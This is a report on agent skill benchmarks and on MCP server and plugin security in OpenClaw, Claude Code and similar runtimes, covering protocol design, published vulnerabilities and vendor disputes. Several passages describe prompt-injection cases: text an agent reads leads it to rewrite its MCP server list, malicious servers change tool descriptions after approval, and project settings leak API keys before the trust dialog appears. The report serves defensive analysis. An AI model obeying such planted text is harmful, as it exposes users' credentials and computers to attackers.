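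The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6). Li and colleagues suggest that models gain most where their training data contains little about the procedure. On one task, detecting intrusions in a computer network, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5%.

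Adding more text didn't always help. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and those with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. The longest, most exhaustive skills raised scores by only 0.7 points. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills than without them, by up to 7.4 points. Some of these skills prescribed a needlessly heavy method, and others replaced a better approach that the model would have taken on its own.

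Agents also did badly with skills they had written for themselves. In three combinations, Li and colleagues had an agent write skills for a task and then try to solve it with them in a fresh session. The pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never found the new skills in the second session, and sometimes it followed instructions that were wrong but confidently stated.

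The design of SkillsBench favours skills. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the skills they used averaged 10.1 out of 12 on their quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. They acknowledge that this is an optimistic scenario. They didn't test whether an equal amount of unrelated text would have had any effect.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, started from the skills instead of the tasks and found almost no benefit. They selected 98 public software engineering skills and paired each with a real code repository. For each skill, a language model wrote ten requirements that the skill should help with, and tests to check them. Han and colleagues then ran each requirement with and without the skill in four combinations of model and runtime, which gave 3,920 pairs of runs. On average, 76.6% of tests passed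 without the skills and 76.9% with them.

Of the 98 skills, 92 had no statistically significant effect, four helped and two did harm. Some of those six effects may be false positives. Han and colleagues counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, and testing 98 skills at that threshold can produce up to about five false positives on average.

The largest effects are more convincing because they appeared in all four combinations. A skill explaining how to use Viper, a library that reads a program's settings, raised the share of tests passed from 59.6% to 77.3%. All 40 runs with the skill used Viper, compared with 20 of the 40 runs without the skill. Many of the other 20 wrote their own settings code, which failed some of the tests. Another skill, on asynchronous programming in Python (a way of handling several tasks at once), lowered the share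 from 83.2% to 66.2%.

Han and colleagues traced how one skill made an agent fail a task. The task asked for four files in a folder named in the request. The skill contained a template for this kind of file, but the template specified a different folder. Without the skill, the agent put the files in the right place and passed all 16 checks. With the skill, it used the template's folder and failed 14 of them. They advise skill authors to explain the procedure compactly and avoid templates with fixed paths and values.

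The same skill can also help one agent and do nothing for another. A skill for testing with Vitest improved Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, by 41.3 points, mostly because the agent began installing the software needed to run the tests. The other three combinations of runtime and model nearly always installed it without the skill. When Han and colleagues ran the same model in Codex and Claude Code, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one runtime and hurt in the other, although many of these differences may be noise because they ran each requirement only once per condition.

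The two benchmarks are less contradictory than they appear, because SkillsBench selected tasks that depend on specialised knowledge, whereas Han and colleagues tested software skills on agents that already passed three quarters of the checks. In both, a skill helped when it supplied a step the agent would otherwise have missed. Han and colleagues took their requirements from the skills, which should have made a benefit easier to show, so their result is a strong reason to doubt that a typical coding skill helps much.

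Neither benchmark tests whether an agent can find the right skill among many. Han and colleagues loaded each skill directly, and Li and colleagues gave the agent only skills chosen for the task. Li and colleagues conclude that finding skills is usually not the main difficulty, but this may not hold for a user with dozens of unrelated skills installed. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* studies this more realistic situation. It reports that searching for skills and then rewriting them raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 57.7% to 65.5%. Rewriting a skill for the task recovered much of the performance lost in realistic conditions, but only if the original was reasonably relevant and well made.

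Dong and colleagues designed SkillBuffBench to measure this loss directly. Each agent will attempt the same tasks with no skills, with skills a person has chosen, and with a whole library to choose from. They will also run each condition with and without memory of earlier sessions, because an agent's own notes can contain the same procedures as a skill. Their 11 models include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are newer than any in the other two benchmarks and may need less help. The team has not yet published results, and the benchmark so far has only four tasks, all in materials science and biology.

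## How does a plugin differ from an MCP server?

An MCP server is a separate program that an agent reaches through a protocol, while a plugin is a package that a user installs into the agent. The package may contain an MCP server or the address of one.

A user can also connect an MCP server through the agent's settings, without a plugin. According to Vellum's *MCP servers*, part of the documentation for an AI assistant that accepts both native plugins and packaged servers, a plugin adds a way to version, install and distribute the server along with everything else it needs. The difference matters most when an author wants to give the agent a new action and must decide whether to run the code inside the agent runtime or in a separate process.

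### One call to a local server

MCP divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host is the agent runtime. It creates one client for each server, and each client exchanges messages only with its own server.

Suppose the deployment assistant comes with a local server, and an engineer asks the agent to return the checkout service to version 4.1. To connect, the runtime first launches the server as a child process, a program that another program starts. The two communicate through standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), named after those channels, sets the rules for this arrangement. Each message fills one line and uses JSON-RPC, a simple format for asking another program to run a named function.

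Earlier versions of the protocol required the client and server to agree on a version in an opening handshake. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the handshake's removal among the main changes in the current revision, dated 28 July 2026. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A client may still begin by asking what the server supports, and every server must be able to answer. A client that also supports older servers should ask first and fall back to the handshake if it gets no reply or an error it doesn't recognise.

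Next, the client asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and argument definitions. The rollback tool takes a service and a version. The runtime makes some or all of this information available to the model, depending on how it loads tools.

The model then asks for the rollback tool and fills in the arguments. The runtime checks whether the user's settings permit the call, and the client sends a message like this one, which would take up a single line in practice:

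```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "rollback",
    "arguments": {"service": "checkout", "version": "4.1"},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The server contacts the deployment platform, carries out the rollback and writes a reply with the request's id so the client can match the two. The runtime passes the result to the model, as with any tool call. The server keeps running until the client closes the server's input. If the server doesn't then exit within a reasonable time, the client forces it to stop.

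If the server crashes halfway through a request, the client should restart it and can send the request again. Repeating a request for a weather forecast is harmless, but the first rollback request may already have reached the platform. The engineer should design the tool so that repeating a call does no damage. For example, "return to version 4.1" is safe to repeat, whereas "go back one version" could undo two releases.

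### The same call to a remote server

A remote server is already running when the client contacts it, and it may serve many clients at once. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the client sends each message as a separate web request to a single address. The server replies with one block of data or with a stream that can include progress reports before the final result. The messages mean the same thing as they do with a local server.

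The request also repeats the method and the tool's name in its headers, the labelled lines that precede the content of a web request. A company's network gateway can then allow health checks and block rollbacks without reading the content. The server must reject a request whose headers don't match its content, because otherwise a client could label a rollback as a health check and get it past the gateway.

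Connecting to an MCP server used to take more work. In an Agentic AI Foundation example based on the November 2025 revision, the client opens a session, receives a session number and sends that number when it lists and calls tools. If the machine that handles a later request doesn't recognise the session, the request fails. Operators with many machines therefore had to share session records across the machines or keep sending each client to the same one. The protocol's maintainers removed sessions so that any machine could answer any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

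A server that needs to keep information between calls now returns a handle, such as a rollback number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The server must not accept the handle as proof of identity, because another user might guess or obtain it.

Sometimes a server needs an answer from the user before it can finish a call. It can't send a request of its own, so it returns a response that marks the call incomplete and lists the questions. The client collects the answers and repeats the original call with them attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to ask users to confirm queries that would delete data. The rollback server could use it to make the engineer confirm the service and version.

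### What a server should see

One design principle of the Model Context Protocol specification is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history, gives each server only the information it needs, and controls any interaction between servers. In the example, the rollback server receives the service, the version and some technical details about the client. The engineer's original request, the model's earlier steps and the results from other tools stay with the host.

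This principle covers only what the host hands over. The model writes the arguments for each tool call, and it can include anything in its context. If the rollback tool has a free-text field called "reason", the model might fill it with a summary of a private discussion about the failed release, which the server's operator would then receive. A tool's description can also lead the model to write more than the tool needs.

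An older feature, sampling, has also weakened the separation. It lets a server request a response from the client's model, and the server could ask the client to include context from all connected servers. The maintainers have deprecated both sampling and that option, but sampling will keep working for at least twelve months after the July revision.

Keeping information from servers can also cause a problem, because the protocol doesn't inherently tell a server which user is behind a request, as Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different*. Suppose the whole team uses one rollback server that logs in to the platform with an administrator's token. A trainee who isn't allowed to roll back a service could do it through the agent, because the platform receives only the administrator's token. Security specialists call such a server a confused deputy, a program with more power than the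 person it acts for. To avoid this, the server has to identify each user, for example through a sign-in token issued for that server, and check what that user may do.

### The rollback tool, built twice

To build the tool as a native OpenClaw plugin, the engineer writes a function that takes a service and a version, contacts the deployment platform and returns a line of text. Her module registers the function with a name, a description and its arguments. When the model calls the tool, OpenClaw runs the function inside the Gateway, without having to start a second program. The function can read the platform's token from the Gateway's settings.

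She can build it as an MCP server by putting the same function in a separate program that answers requests to list and call tools. The package then needs an entry for the server in mcp.json. She writes more code, but colleagues can use the server from Codex, Cursor or any other runtime that supports MCP, whereas the native version works only in OpenClaw.

Credentials are harder to handle in the packaged version because the package can't include the platform's token. The server also can't rely on an environment variable for the token, because Agent Plugins' *MCP runtime* lets the runtime remove environment variables before it starts a local server.

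Vellum is stricter than the format requires. Its assistant can store credentials for MCP servers, but it never gives them to a server that came with a plugin. The plugin's author chooses the server's name and address, so a plugin could otherwise use the name of a server the user already trusts and have the assistant send that server's credential to the author's machine.

The two versions can also differ in whether the user gets a prompt before a tool runs. In Vellum, a native tool's author sets an explicit risk level. The mcp.json file has no field for risk, so Vellum treats a packaged server's tools as low-risk and, by default, runs them without a prompt. The rollback would therefore run unprompted in the packaged server version, even though its code is further from the runtime, unless the server itself requested confirmation or the user changed the setting. To change it, the user must write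 a separate entry for the server, which completely replaces the plugin's entry, including the connection details.

Vellum recommends a native tool when the author is writing the action from scratch and a packaged server when one already exists. This is sensible for a team that uses one agent and trusts its own code. If the tool comes from a stranger, the user can read a native module before installing it, but the module has all of the runtime's authority once it loads. A remote server has far less authority on the user's computer, but the user can't read its code.

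### Four places where added code can run

The table shows what code can normally reach in each place, assuming no further restrictions. The sandbox row describes a local MCP server that the user or the runtime has confined.

| Where the code runs | Conversation | Secrets | Other tools | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the runtime | All of it | Everything the runtime holds | Can call, change or block them | Everything the runtime's account can open | Everything the computer can reach |
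| Local child process | Call arguments, plus any saved transcripts its account can open | Its own, plus inherited variables and readable key files | None through MCP, but it can start other programs | Everything the user's account can open | Everything the computer can reach |
| Sandbox | Call arguments | Those the user or runtime passes in | None through MCP | Folders the sandbox permits | Addresses the sandbox permits |
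| Remote machine | Call arguments | The token for its own service, plus whatever its operator stores | None directly | None on the user's computer, unless a call includes their contents | The operator's network |

A package without an MCP server can still run code in a local child process, because hooks and skill scripts often run that way. In every row, the code also returns text to the model, and that text may lead the model to use other tools on the code's behalf.

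A remote server can sometimes reach the user's network through the client. During sign-in, the server gives the client web addresses to contact, and a malicious server can include an address inside that network. The client then makes a request that the attacker could not have made from outside. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises clients to refuse private addresses, including when a permitted address redirects to one.

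### Why a separate process is not a limit on authority

The two middle rows of the table can describe the same program, differing only in the sandbox. An operating system normally keeps the memory of separate processes apart, so a local server can't register hooks in the runtime or replace the part that assembles the context, and a crash in the server doesn't have to stop the agent. These are advantages over native code, which runs inside the runtime and can misuse it.

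But a child process normally runs under the same account as its parent, so it has that account's permissions. If the time-zone converter were a local MCP server, it could still read the developer's private keys and send them elsewhere without the agent's help.

The project's maintainers acknowledge in their security policy, as summarised by Model Context Protocol, that a client and the local server it starts may run with equivalent privileges. They list attacks between the two among the intentional behaviours that they don't count as vulnerabilities.

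The MCP maintainers do ask runtimes to protect users in other ways. A client that offers one-click setup of local servers must show the exact command in full, label it as potentially dangerous and wait for approval. The maintainers also recommend running the server in a sandbox with few default privileges. Approval alone is a weak check, since the command usually shows the program's name but little about what the program does.

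A local server that communicates only through standard input and output is protected from other programs. If it listens for web requests instead, other software on the computer may be able to reach it. A website the user visits may also be able to reach it, if the site tricks the browser into treating the local server as part of the site. The choice of channel does not affect what the server can do to the user.

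### The dispute over local servers

In 2026, who should guard against this became a matter of public dispute. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* claimed that MCP had a critical vulnerability at its core that let attackers run commands on other people's computers. OX sells security products and has added detection of the problem to them.

The claim concerns the official software development kits, the libraries developers use to build MCP clients and servers. To start a local server, an application gives the library a command, and the library runs it. An outsider who can influence that command can choose what the application's computer runs. For example, a web application might let visitors who haven't logged in open its settings page for adding MCP servers.

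OX found this mistake in real products. It reported executing commands on six live platforms, made more than 30 disclosures, and listed ten affected products with entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. For four of the ten, OX described an attack through the user interface that required no login. Only three products had a patch when OX published the list.

The total exposure is much less certain. OX cites more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. One developer or automated build system can download a library many times, so the number of downloads isn't the number of affected users. A publicly accessible server is vulnerable to this attack only if outsiders can also influence the command that starts a program.

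OX also tested coding tools, where an outsider can attack by writing text that the agent reads. The text can lead the agent to change its own list of MCP servers, and the tool may then start whatever program the new entry specifies. OX considers Cursor, VS Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI vulnerable, but the attack on Windsurf was the only one that needed no action by the user. In the others, the user had to do something, such as accept a change.

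Anthropic declined to change the design. According to OX, it replied that the behaviour was by design, that the way MCP starts local servers was a secure default, and that developers were responsible for checking the input. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic called the behaviour "expected". Other makers gave similar answers, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that strongly criticises them. Cursor said that the user has to accept the change to the configuration, and Google called the behaviour in Gemini CLI a known issue that it didn't plan to fix soon. According to the post, Anthropic later added advice to its security document to use local server adapters with caution, but didn't change the code.

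Anthropic and OX disagree about whether the library should trust the command it receives. Anthropic has a good argument that this function exists to start programs, and that a library can't determine whether a command came from the user or an attacker. The application that accepted the command can determine that more easily. OX argues that many developers make the same mistake, so one change to the libraries would protect more people than dozens of separate patches.

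OX proposed that the libraries start only programs declared in a manifest, or only commands on an approved list. Its findings suggest that an approved list would help less than OX claims. One of the ten products, Upsonic, already had such a list, and OX got around it by passing arguments to permitted commands that download and run packages. A rule based on manifests would stop a visitor from running a command by typing it into a web form, but it wouldn't stop the author of a malicious plugin, who writes the manifest.

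A safer default would probably have prevented some of the cases OX found, even though the underlying mistake was in the applications. Someone who runs a known MCP server on her own computer is exposed to this attack only if something else can edit the server's configuration, which an agent with permission to edit files may be able to do.

Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. In the protocol's July 2026 revision, the client still starts a local server as a child process.

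### Servers that change after approval

Running the server on another machine keeps its code away from the user's files, but the user has no control over when that code changes. Suppose a company reviews and approves the deployment assistant, then pins its package, which contains only the remote server's address, to one commit. The server's operator could later add a tool that deletes old versions, rewrite the description of the rollback tool, or keep the description and change what the rollback does. None of these changes affects the package's files, so the commit hash stays the same and pinning doesn't prevent them.

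Schneider notes that a malicious operator can switch tool descriptions at will or on a timer, without any action by the victim. A tool that users approved when it was harmless can then become harmful. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* includes this risk among the threats to the company's server, which connects agents to a store of passwords and keys.

The protocol gives clients ways to detect some changes. A client can request the tool list again or subscribe to notices that the list has changed. The server also sets an expiry time on each list, which limits how long the client may reuse its copy. These features keep the agent's information up to date, but they don't require the runtime to ask the user for approval again. A malicious operator could also send no notice.

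A runtime could save the list of tools that the user approved and compare it with each new one. The July revision makes this easier, because the list should no longer vary between connections and servers should return tools in a consistent order. But the comparison covers only names, descriptions and arguments, so it would miss a change that the operator makes only to the code behind a tool.

Schneider writes that changes to a local server arrive in a package update that the user must install, so the user has a chance to inspect them, although few people do. The user can lose that chance when a plugin starts its server through a tool that downloads a package each time it is needed. Vellum's sample configuration does this with npx, a tool for running JavaScript packages, and doesn't name a version. Pinning the plugin keeps that line of configuration the same, but the package it refers to can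 still change.

A company can avoid depending on a remote operator by running its own copy of the server, pinned to one version and preferably in a sandbox. HashiCorp recommends running its Vault MCP server locally, mainly to limit the exposure of stored secrets to the public internet.

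## What can plugin code do inside the agent runtime?

Plugin code can do harm without the model. A native module can run as soon as the runtime loads it, and a hook runs when its event occurs. Either can copy a private key to another computer without passing anything through the model's context. The conversation can look normal, and even a model that refuses every dangerous request would not stop the copying.

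### What the deployment assistant needs and what it gets

The version of the deployment assistant that the engineer wrote as a native OpenClaw plugin checks the health of a release, rolls back a bad one and announces the result in the team's release channel. For this it needs the deployment platform's address, a token for the platform, and permission to post in that one channel.

The module can access far more because OpenClaw loads it into the Gateway. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the Gateway holds the chat connections, the configuration, the credentials and the interface for controlling the agent.

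| | What the task needs | What a module in the Gateway can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The platform's address and token | All the Gateway's settings, including those of other plugins |
| Model keys | None | The keys for every model provider the owner has set up |
| Chat accounts | Posting in the release channel | Every connected account |
| Files | None | Every file the owner's account can open |
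| Other plugins' data | None | Saved sessions, transcripts and the data other plugins store |
| Commands | None | Any program the owner's account can run |

The engineer didn't ask for most of the access in the right-hand column, and the owner never agreed to it item by item. The module has this access only because of the process it runs in, which makes the authority ambient.

The Cloud Security Alliance warns in a threat analysis of OpenClaw that the configuration files hold model providers' API keys. An attacker could use these keys to run up charges or use the provider under the owner's identity. OpenClaw rejects a configuration file that every user of the computer can read. This keeps other accounts from reading the keys, but a plugin runs under the owner's account and can still open the file.

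Most of OpenClaw's other restrictions have the same gap, because they govern what the model may ask for. For example, OpenClaw lets only the owner use the tool that reads the Gateway's configuration, since its output can expose secrets and details of the owner's computers, but a module can read the configuration without that tool. An owner can also confine the agent's messages to the current conversation, but the setting doesn't cover messages sent from the command line outside any conversation, and a module can run commands.

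A plugin in the Gateway may also be able to reach other computers. If the owner has paired a Mac with the Gateway, the Gateway can run commands on it, subject to approval rules stored on the Mac, and the plugin could probably use that connection.

OpenClaw warns that a bug in a native plugin can crash or destabilise the Gateway. A fault in even a harmless release checker could therefore cut off every chat channel the agent serves.

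### OpenClaw's position: plugins are trusted code

OpenClaw's *docs(security): clarify trusted plugin boundary*, a change to the project's security policy, places plugins in the "trusted computing base", the part of a system that the security of everything else depends on. Installing or enabling a plugin gives it the same trust as any local code on the Gateway's computer. Under the policy, plugins are expected to be able to read files and environment variables or run commands.

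The policy also limits what counts as a vulnerability. A report must show that someone got past a boundary, for example by loading a plugin without authentication or by evading the list of permitted plugins. Malicious behaviour by a plugin that the owner installed and trusted does not qualify.

OpenClaw applied this reasoning in GitHub security advisory GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf, dated 3 March 2026, after a researcher reported an OpenClaw function that lets plugins run commands on the host computer. According to OSV's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026), a copy of the advisory in a public vulnerability database, the function crosses no additional sandbox boundary because plugins already have the same operating-system privileges as OpenClaw. The advisory tells owners to install only trusted plugins and to list them explicitly.

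The record's summary fields are misleading on their own. They classify the issue as command injection, score it 6.9 out of 10, and list 2026.2.19 as the fixed version. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) advises users to upgrade to that version, but the only change it describes is to the security policy, which now explains that such functions are conveniences and not a sandbox. An owner who upgrades may see a security scanner's warning disappear even though the plugins can still run commands.

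#### Reasons for the position

OpenClaw is right that its function for starting other programs adds almost nothing to a plugin's power. A JavaScript module can already start them through the engine's standard library, so removing the function would barely slow a malicious author and would inconvenience honest ones.

The position also fits OpenClaw's default setup. OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent, and by default the model's own shell commands run on the Gateway's computer without asking for approval. In that setup, a plugin that runs commands can do little that the agent couldn't already do.

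A written policy also lets volunteers quickly reject reports such as "plugins execute code", which OpenClaw lists as an example of a bad report, and spend their time on authentication bugs and sandbox escapes. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports, of which it published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. It closed 95 of the 109 reports marked critical, or 87%. The 87% isn't independent evidence that the reports were worthless, though, because OpenClaw judged them by its own rules.

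#### Reasons against it

OpenClaw's weak point is that trust is all or nothing. An owner might be willing to give the deployment assistant a platform token but not her family's chat messages. She can't grant one without the other. The time-zone converter gets as much authority as the component that talks to the model.

OpenClaw can confine the agent's tools to a sandbox, but the Gateway and its native plugins still run outside it, on the host computer. Turning on the sandbox therefore restricts the model's commands but not the plugins' commands. The owner can instead run the whole Gateway in a container, which shields the rest of the computer but leaves plugins in the same container as the Gateway's credentials.

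Trusting an author's intentions also doesn't protect an owner from the author's mistakes. One plugin, rtk-rewrite, converts the agent's shell commands into equivalents for another tool. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-55249*, version 1.0.0 handled the text of those commands unsafely, so anyone who could influence a command could run others of their choice. (CVE numbers identify entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.) Nothing suggests the author meant harm.

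In another case the mistake was OpenClaw's. Native plugins can open network routes, as the deployment assistant does to receive failure reports, and OpenClaw handled some requests from these routes as if they came from an administrator. Averlon's *GHSA-xw77-45gv-p728* describes how an outsider who hadn't logged in could contact a plugin's route and then delete sessions, read their contents or start the agent. This was possible even if the plugin was neither malicious nor badly written. The flaw has a severity score of 9.4.

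OpenClaw gives plugin authors safer building blocks. Its file library, fs-safe, refuses to write outside a plugin's workspace, and its network layer, Proxyline, sends traffic through a proxy where the owner can block addresses. These catch mistakes by well-meaning authors. The project says that fs-safe is not a sandbox and that some kinds of network traffic, including traffic from separate programs, can bypass Proxyline. It wants plugins that avoid the safer functions to lose standing in its catalogue over time.

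Claw Patrol, by contrast, runs plugins in a sandbox unless they declare that they can't work in one, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev. A plugin that needs full access, perhaps to use the owner's cloud credentials, stays off until the owner approves it. When a plugin is first used, Claw Patrol also records the network access the plugin declares, then blocks any upgrade that declares more.

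The documentation describes a design and doesn't test how well the sandbox contains plugin code. The first set of network permissions takes effect without the owner being asked. A deployment plugin that runs the platform's own command-line tool would probably have to request full access, as would many useful plugins. But the time-zone converter wouldn't, and OpenClaw's design gives it full access anyway.

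OpenClaw's public statements aren't fully consistent either. According to the security programme page on its trust site, the programme covers the entire ecosystem, including third-party plugins, and nothing is out of scope. The security policy, however, excludes malicious behaviour by an installed plugin. The two are compatible if the programme accepts reports of flaws in plugins and the policy excludes only misuse of the trust granted to them, but a user who reads only the programme page could expect more protection than she has.

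The trusted-code position is an accurate warning about how OpenClaw works, and the March advisory follows from it, but the position is weaker as a defence of the design. It suits an owner who runs a few plugins from authors she knows, but it puts a heavy burden on anyone who installs plugins from strangers.

### Hooks run without a decision by the model

Plugin packages keep their code out of the runtime's process, but their hooks can still act without the model choosing to run them. According to Anthropic's definition, quoted in *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, a hook in Claude Code can be a shell command, a web address that Claude Code contacts, or a prompt to a language model.

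The model can't skip a hook. This is useful for everyday jobs, such as notifying the user when Claude is waiting for input, which Anthropic suggests, but it also makes harmful hooks reliable. A harmful hook that runs at the start of every session acts without the user asking for anything, opening a particular file or approving a tool call.

A command hook is an ordinary program on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Code* documentation, plugin hooks run alongside the user's own, and all hooks for one event run in parallel. A user's safety hook therefore doesn't check a plugin's hook before it runs. Plugin hooks can also read the standard environment variables, including any keys stored there.

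According to Anthropic, a hook that runs before a tool call can also return a permission decision, so hook code may help determine whether the call goes ahead.

Hooks are only one of the ways a Claude Code plugin brings code with it, according to Pluto Security, a company that rates the risk of add-ons for Claude. A plugin can also include executable programs, which the shell can then find by name for the rest of the session, and it can start local servers and background monitors. One installation command turns on all of these, and anyone can check that it doesn't ask about each part separately. Pluto argues that most users never list the parts they are agreeing to, though its business gives it an interest in that conclusion.

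Native hooks in OpenClaw can do more than rewrite messages or cancel actions. One type can change the prompt before the model receives it, and another can change which model or provider handles a request. A malicious hook that changes the provider could send an entire conversation to a company the owner never chose.

OpenClaw also supports plugins that register only hooks. Such a plugin adds nothing to the model's tool list, so an owner can't find it by asking the agent what tools it has. The owner has to check the installed plugins instead.

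### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

Under both OpenClaw's policy and Claude Code's design, code from a stranger should do nothing until the user consents, after which it may do a great deal. The runtime therefore has to get consent before it runs the code, and both products have got this order wrong.

A project folder can contain settings for Claude Code, including hooks and MCP servers, so that a team can share one setup. When a developer downloads a stranger's project, she downloads its settings too. Claude Code asks at startup whether she trusts the folder, and it shouldn't act on the project's settings until she says yes.

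GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes a bug in the startup trust dialog that let a project make Claude Code run code before the user had accepted the dialog. The user only had to start Claude Code in the untrusted folder. According to Pluto, the code came from the project's settings file and its list of MCP servers. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), the official record, gives version 1.0.111 as the fix. An assessment attached to that record on 3 October 2025 listed no known exploitation.

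The other flaw, published in January 2026, didn't require the attacker to run any code on the developer's computer. Claude Code lets a user change the address to which it sends requests for the model, which is useful for companies that route such traffic through their own servers. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* sets out the sequence:

1. An attacker publishes a project whose settings file replaces the normal address with one the attacker controls.
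2. A developer downloads the project and starts Claude Code in its folder.
3. Claude Code reads the settings and immediately sends requests to the attacker's address, possibly including the developer's API key.
4. Claude Code then asks whether she trusts the folder.

A developer's key could already have leaked by the time she answered no at the last step. GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) lists the flaw as a data leak before trust confirmation. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.0.65. Automatic updates delivered both fixes, so the people still at risk are those who update by hand and haven't done so.

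The fix changed the order of events but not what a project's settings can do. Backslash Security, another security company, notes that a settings file in a project can still contain the address. If the developer accepts the trust dialog, her requests go to that address. The attacker's server can answer as the real service would, and Claude Code neither shows her the address nor asks a second question about it. She can reduce this risk by reading the project's settings files on the code-hosting site before starting an agent in the folder.

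MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes a similar flaw in Claude Code before version 1.0.39. Code from plugins for Yarn, a program that installs JavaScript packages, also ran before the user had accepted the dialog. Pluto lists another case from August 2025 that involved hooks.

OpenClaw had the same problem with native plugins, and the consequences are worse because their code runs inside the Gateway. According to Vulners' *GHSA-99QW-6MR3-36QR*, OpenClaw used to find and load plugins from a folder in the current project without a trust or installation step, so a malicious project's plugin ran as soon as someone started OpenClaw there. OpenClaw now leaves such plugins off until the owner enables them, but two later flaws bypassed this consent step.

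Both flaws involved plugins that connect the agent to chat services. OpenClaw comes with several of these, each with its own identifier. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-41295* describes how a plugin in a downloaded project could claim one of these identifiers, and OpenClaw would run the impostor while the user was setting up or logging in to that chat service. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.4.2. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-43571* (2026), a record kept by Croatia's national computer emergency team, describes a closely related flaw. When OpenClaw looked up a chat service during setup, it considered the project's plugins before its own. Version 2026.4.10 fixed this.

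OpenClaw deliberately lets a project's plugin replace a built-in plugin of the same name once the owner has enabled it, so that developers can test fixes. The two flaws let this happen without the owner's agreement.

All these cases count as vulnerabilities under OpenClaw's policy or Anthropic's, because the code ran before the user agreed to it. If the same code runs after the user agrees, neither company considers it a flaw. For example, Pluto reported an issue with Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's own marketplace that reads rule files from the project. Anthropic closed the report as working as designed, saying that the trust dialog is the security boundary and that Claude Code intentionally loads project hooks and plugin configuration once the user accepts the dialog.

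This is a consistent rule, and software that shares settings between colleagues needs some rule like it. But a single approval covers every setting in the folder, including ones the user has never seen. Pluto objects that this leaves the defence to the user, which is a fair complaint for a developer who opens several unfamiliar projects a week.

### Flaws in the runtime's own code

The trust dialog and the list of permitted plugins are also code in the runtime, so they can contain mistakes. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies such mistakes systematically. It names three local agent runtimes, OpenClaw, Nanobot and PicoClaw, but evaluates only OpenClaw.

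Zhang and colleagues started from the 602 advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They dropped 130 because they couldn't identify the code change that fixed the problem, and 26 because the fix changed no JavaScript or TypeScript code. A fix that only rewrote the security policy, like the one described in the March advisory, would fall into the second group. This left 446 flaws, of which 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity.

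The most common kinds were these:

| Kind of flaw | Advisories | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation bypass | 77 | Someone gets around a check on what they may do |
| Path traversal | 31 | A file path leads outside the folder it should stay in |
| Command injection | 30 | Input meant as data becomes part of a command |
| Improper access control | 21 | The runtime doesn't properly restrict a resource |
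| Server-side request forgery | 20 | The runtime contacts an address on an attacker's behalf |
| Missing authorisation | 18 | The runtime performs no check at all |

Several of these kinds have been familiar in web software for decades. Zhang and colleagues argue that they matter more in an agent runtime because every stage has the full privileges of the person who started it, so no internal barrier contains a mistake in one component. In their example, a harmless skill doesn't keep the user safe if the loader runs its setup step before the permission check. The flaws in the trust dialogs were of this kind.

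In the audit, Zhang and colleagues tested two widely used automatic scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, which search source code for patterns associated with known kinds of flaw. They wrote new rules for both based on the 229 advisories from before 1 April, then ran them once on the 217 later ones. With the scanners' standard rules, Semgrep flagged 21.7% of the later flaws and CodeQL 13.8%. With the new rules added, the figures rose to 66.8% and 75.1%.

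These percentages are generous because a scanner got credit for any warning in a file that the fix had changed, even if the warning concerned something else. The researchers chose this measure because a fix is often some distance from the faulty line, and they acknowledge that it can overcount.

The results were much worse on the complete program. Zhang and colleagues scanned OpenClaw's code as of 5 June 2026, which had about 16,400 files. The new rules produced about 3,500 warnings in Semgrep and 3,800 in CodeQL. One reviewer checked 25 warnings from each tool and judged three in each sample correct, or 12%. A warning counted as correct if the code matched the pattern the rule describes, whether or not an attacker could exploit it.

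The reviewer's sample was spread across the different rules, and all six correct warnings came from narrow ones. None came from the rules that generated the most warnings, so it would be a mistake to take 12% of all the warnings and conclude that OpenClaw has hundreds of undiscovered flaws.

OpenClaw uses the same kind of scanning but keeps only precise rules, because it believes developers learn to ignore a scanner that raises too many false alarms. It said in May 2026 that it had 148 rules, based on past advisories and other findings, which check each proposed code change. This approach suits catching old mistakes that return, while the researchers' broader rules might help a specialist with time to sort through thousands of warnings.

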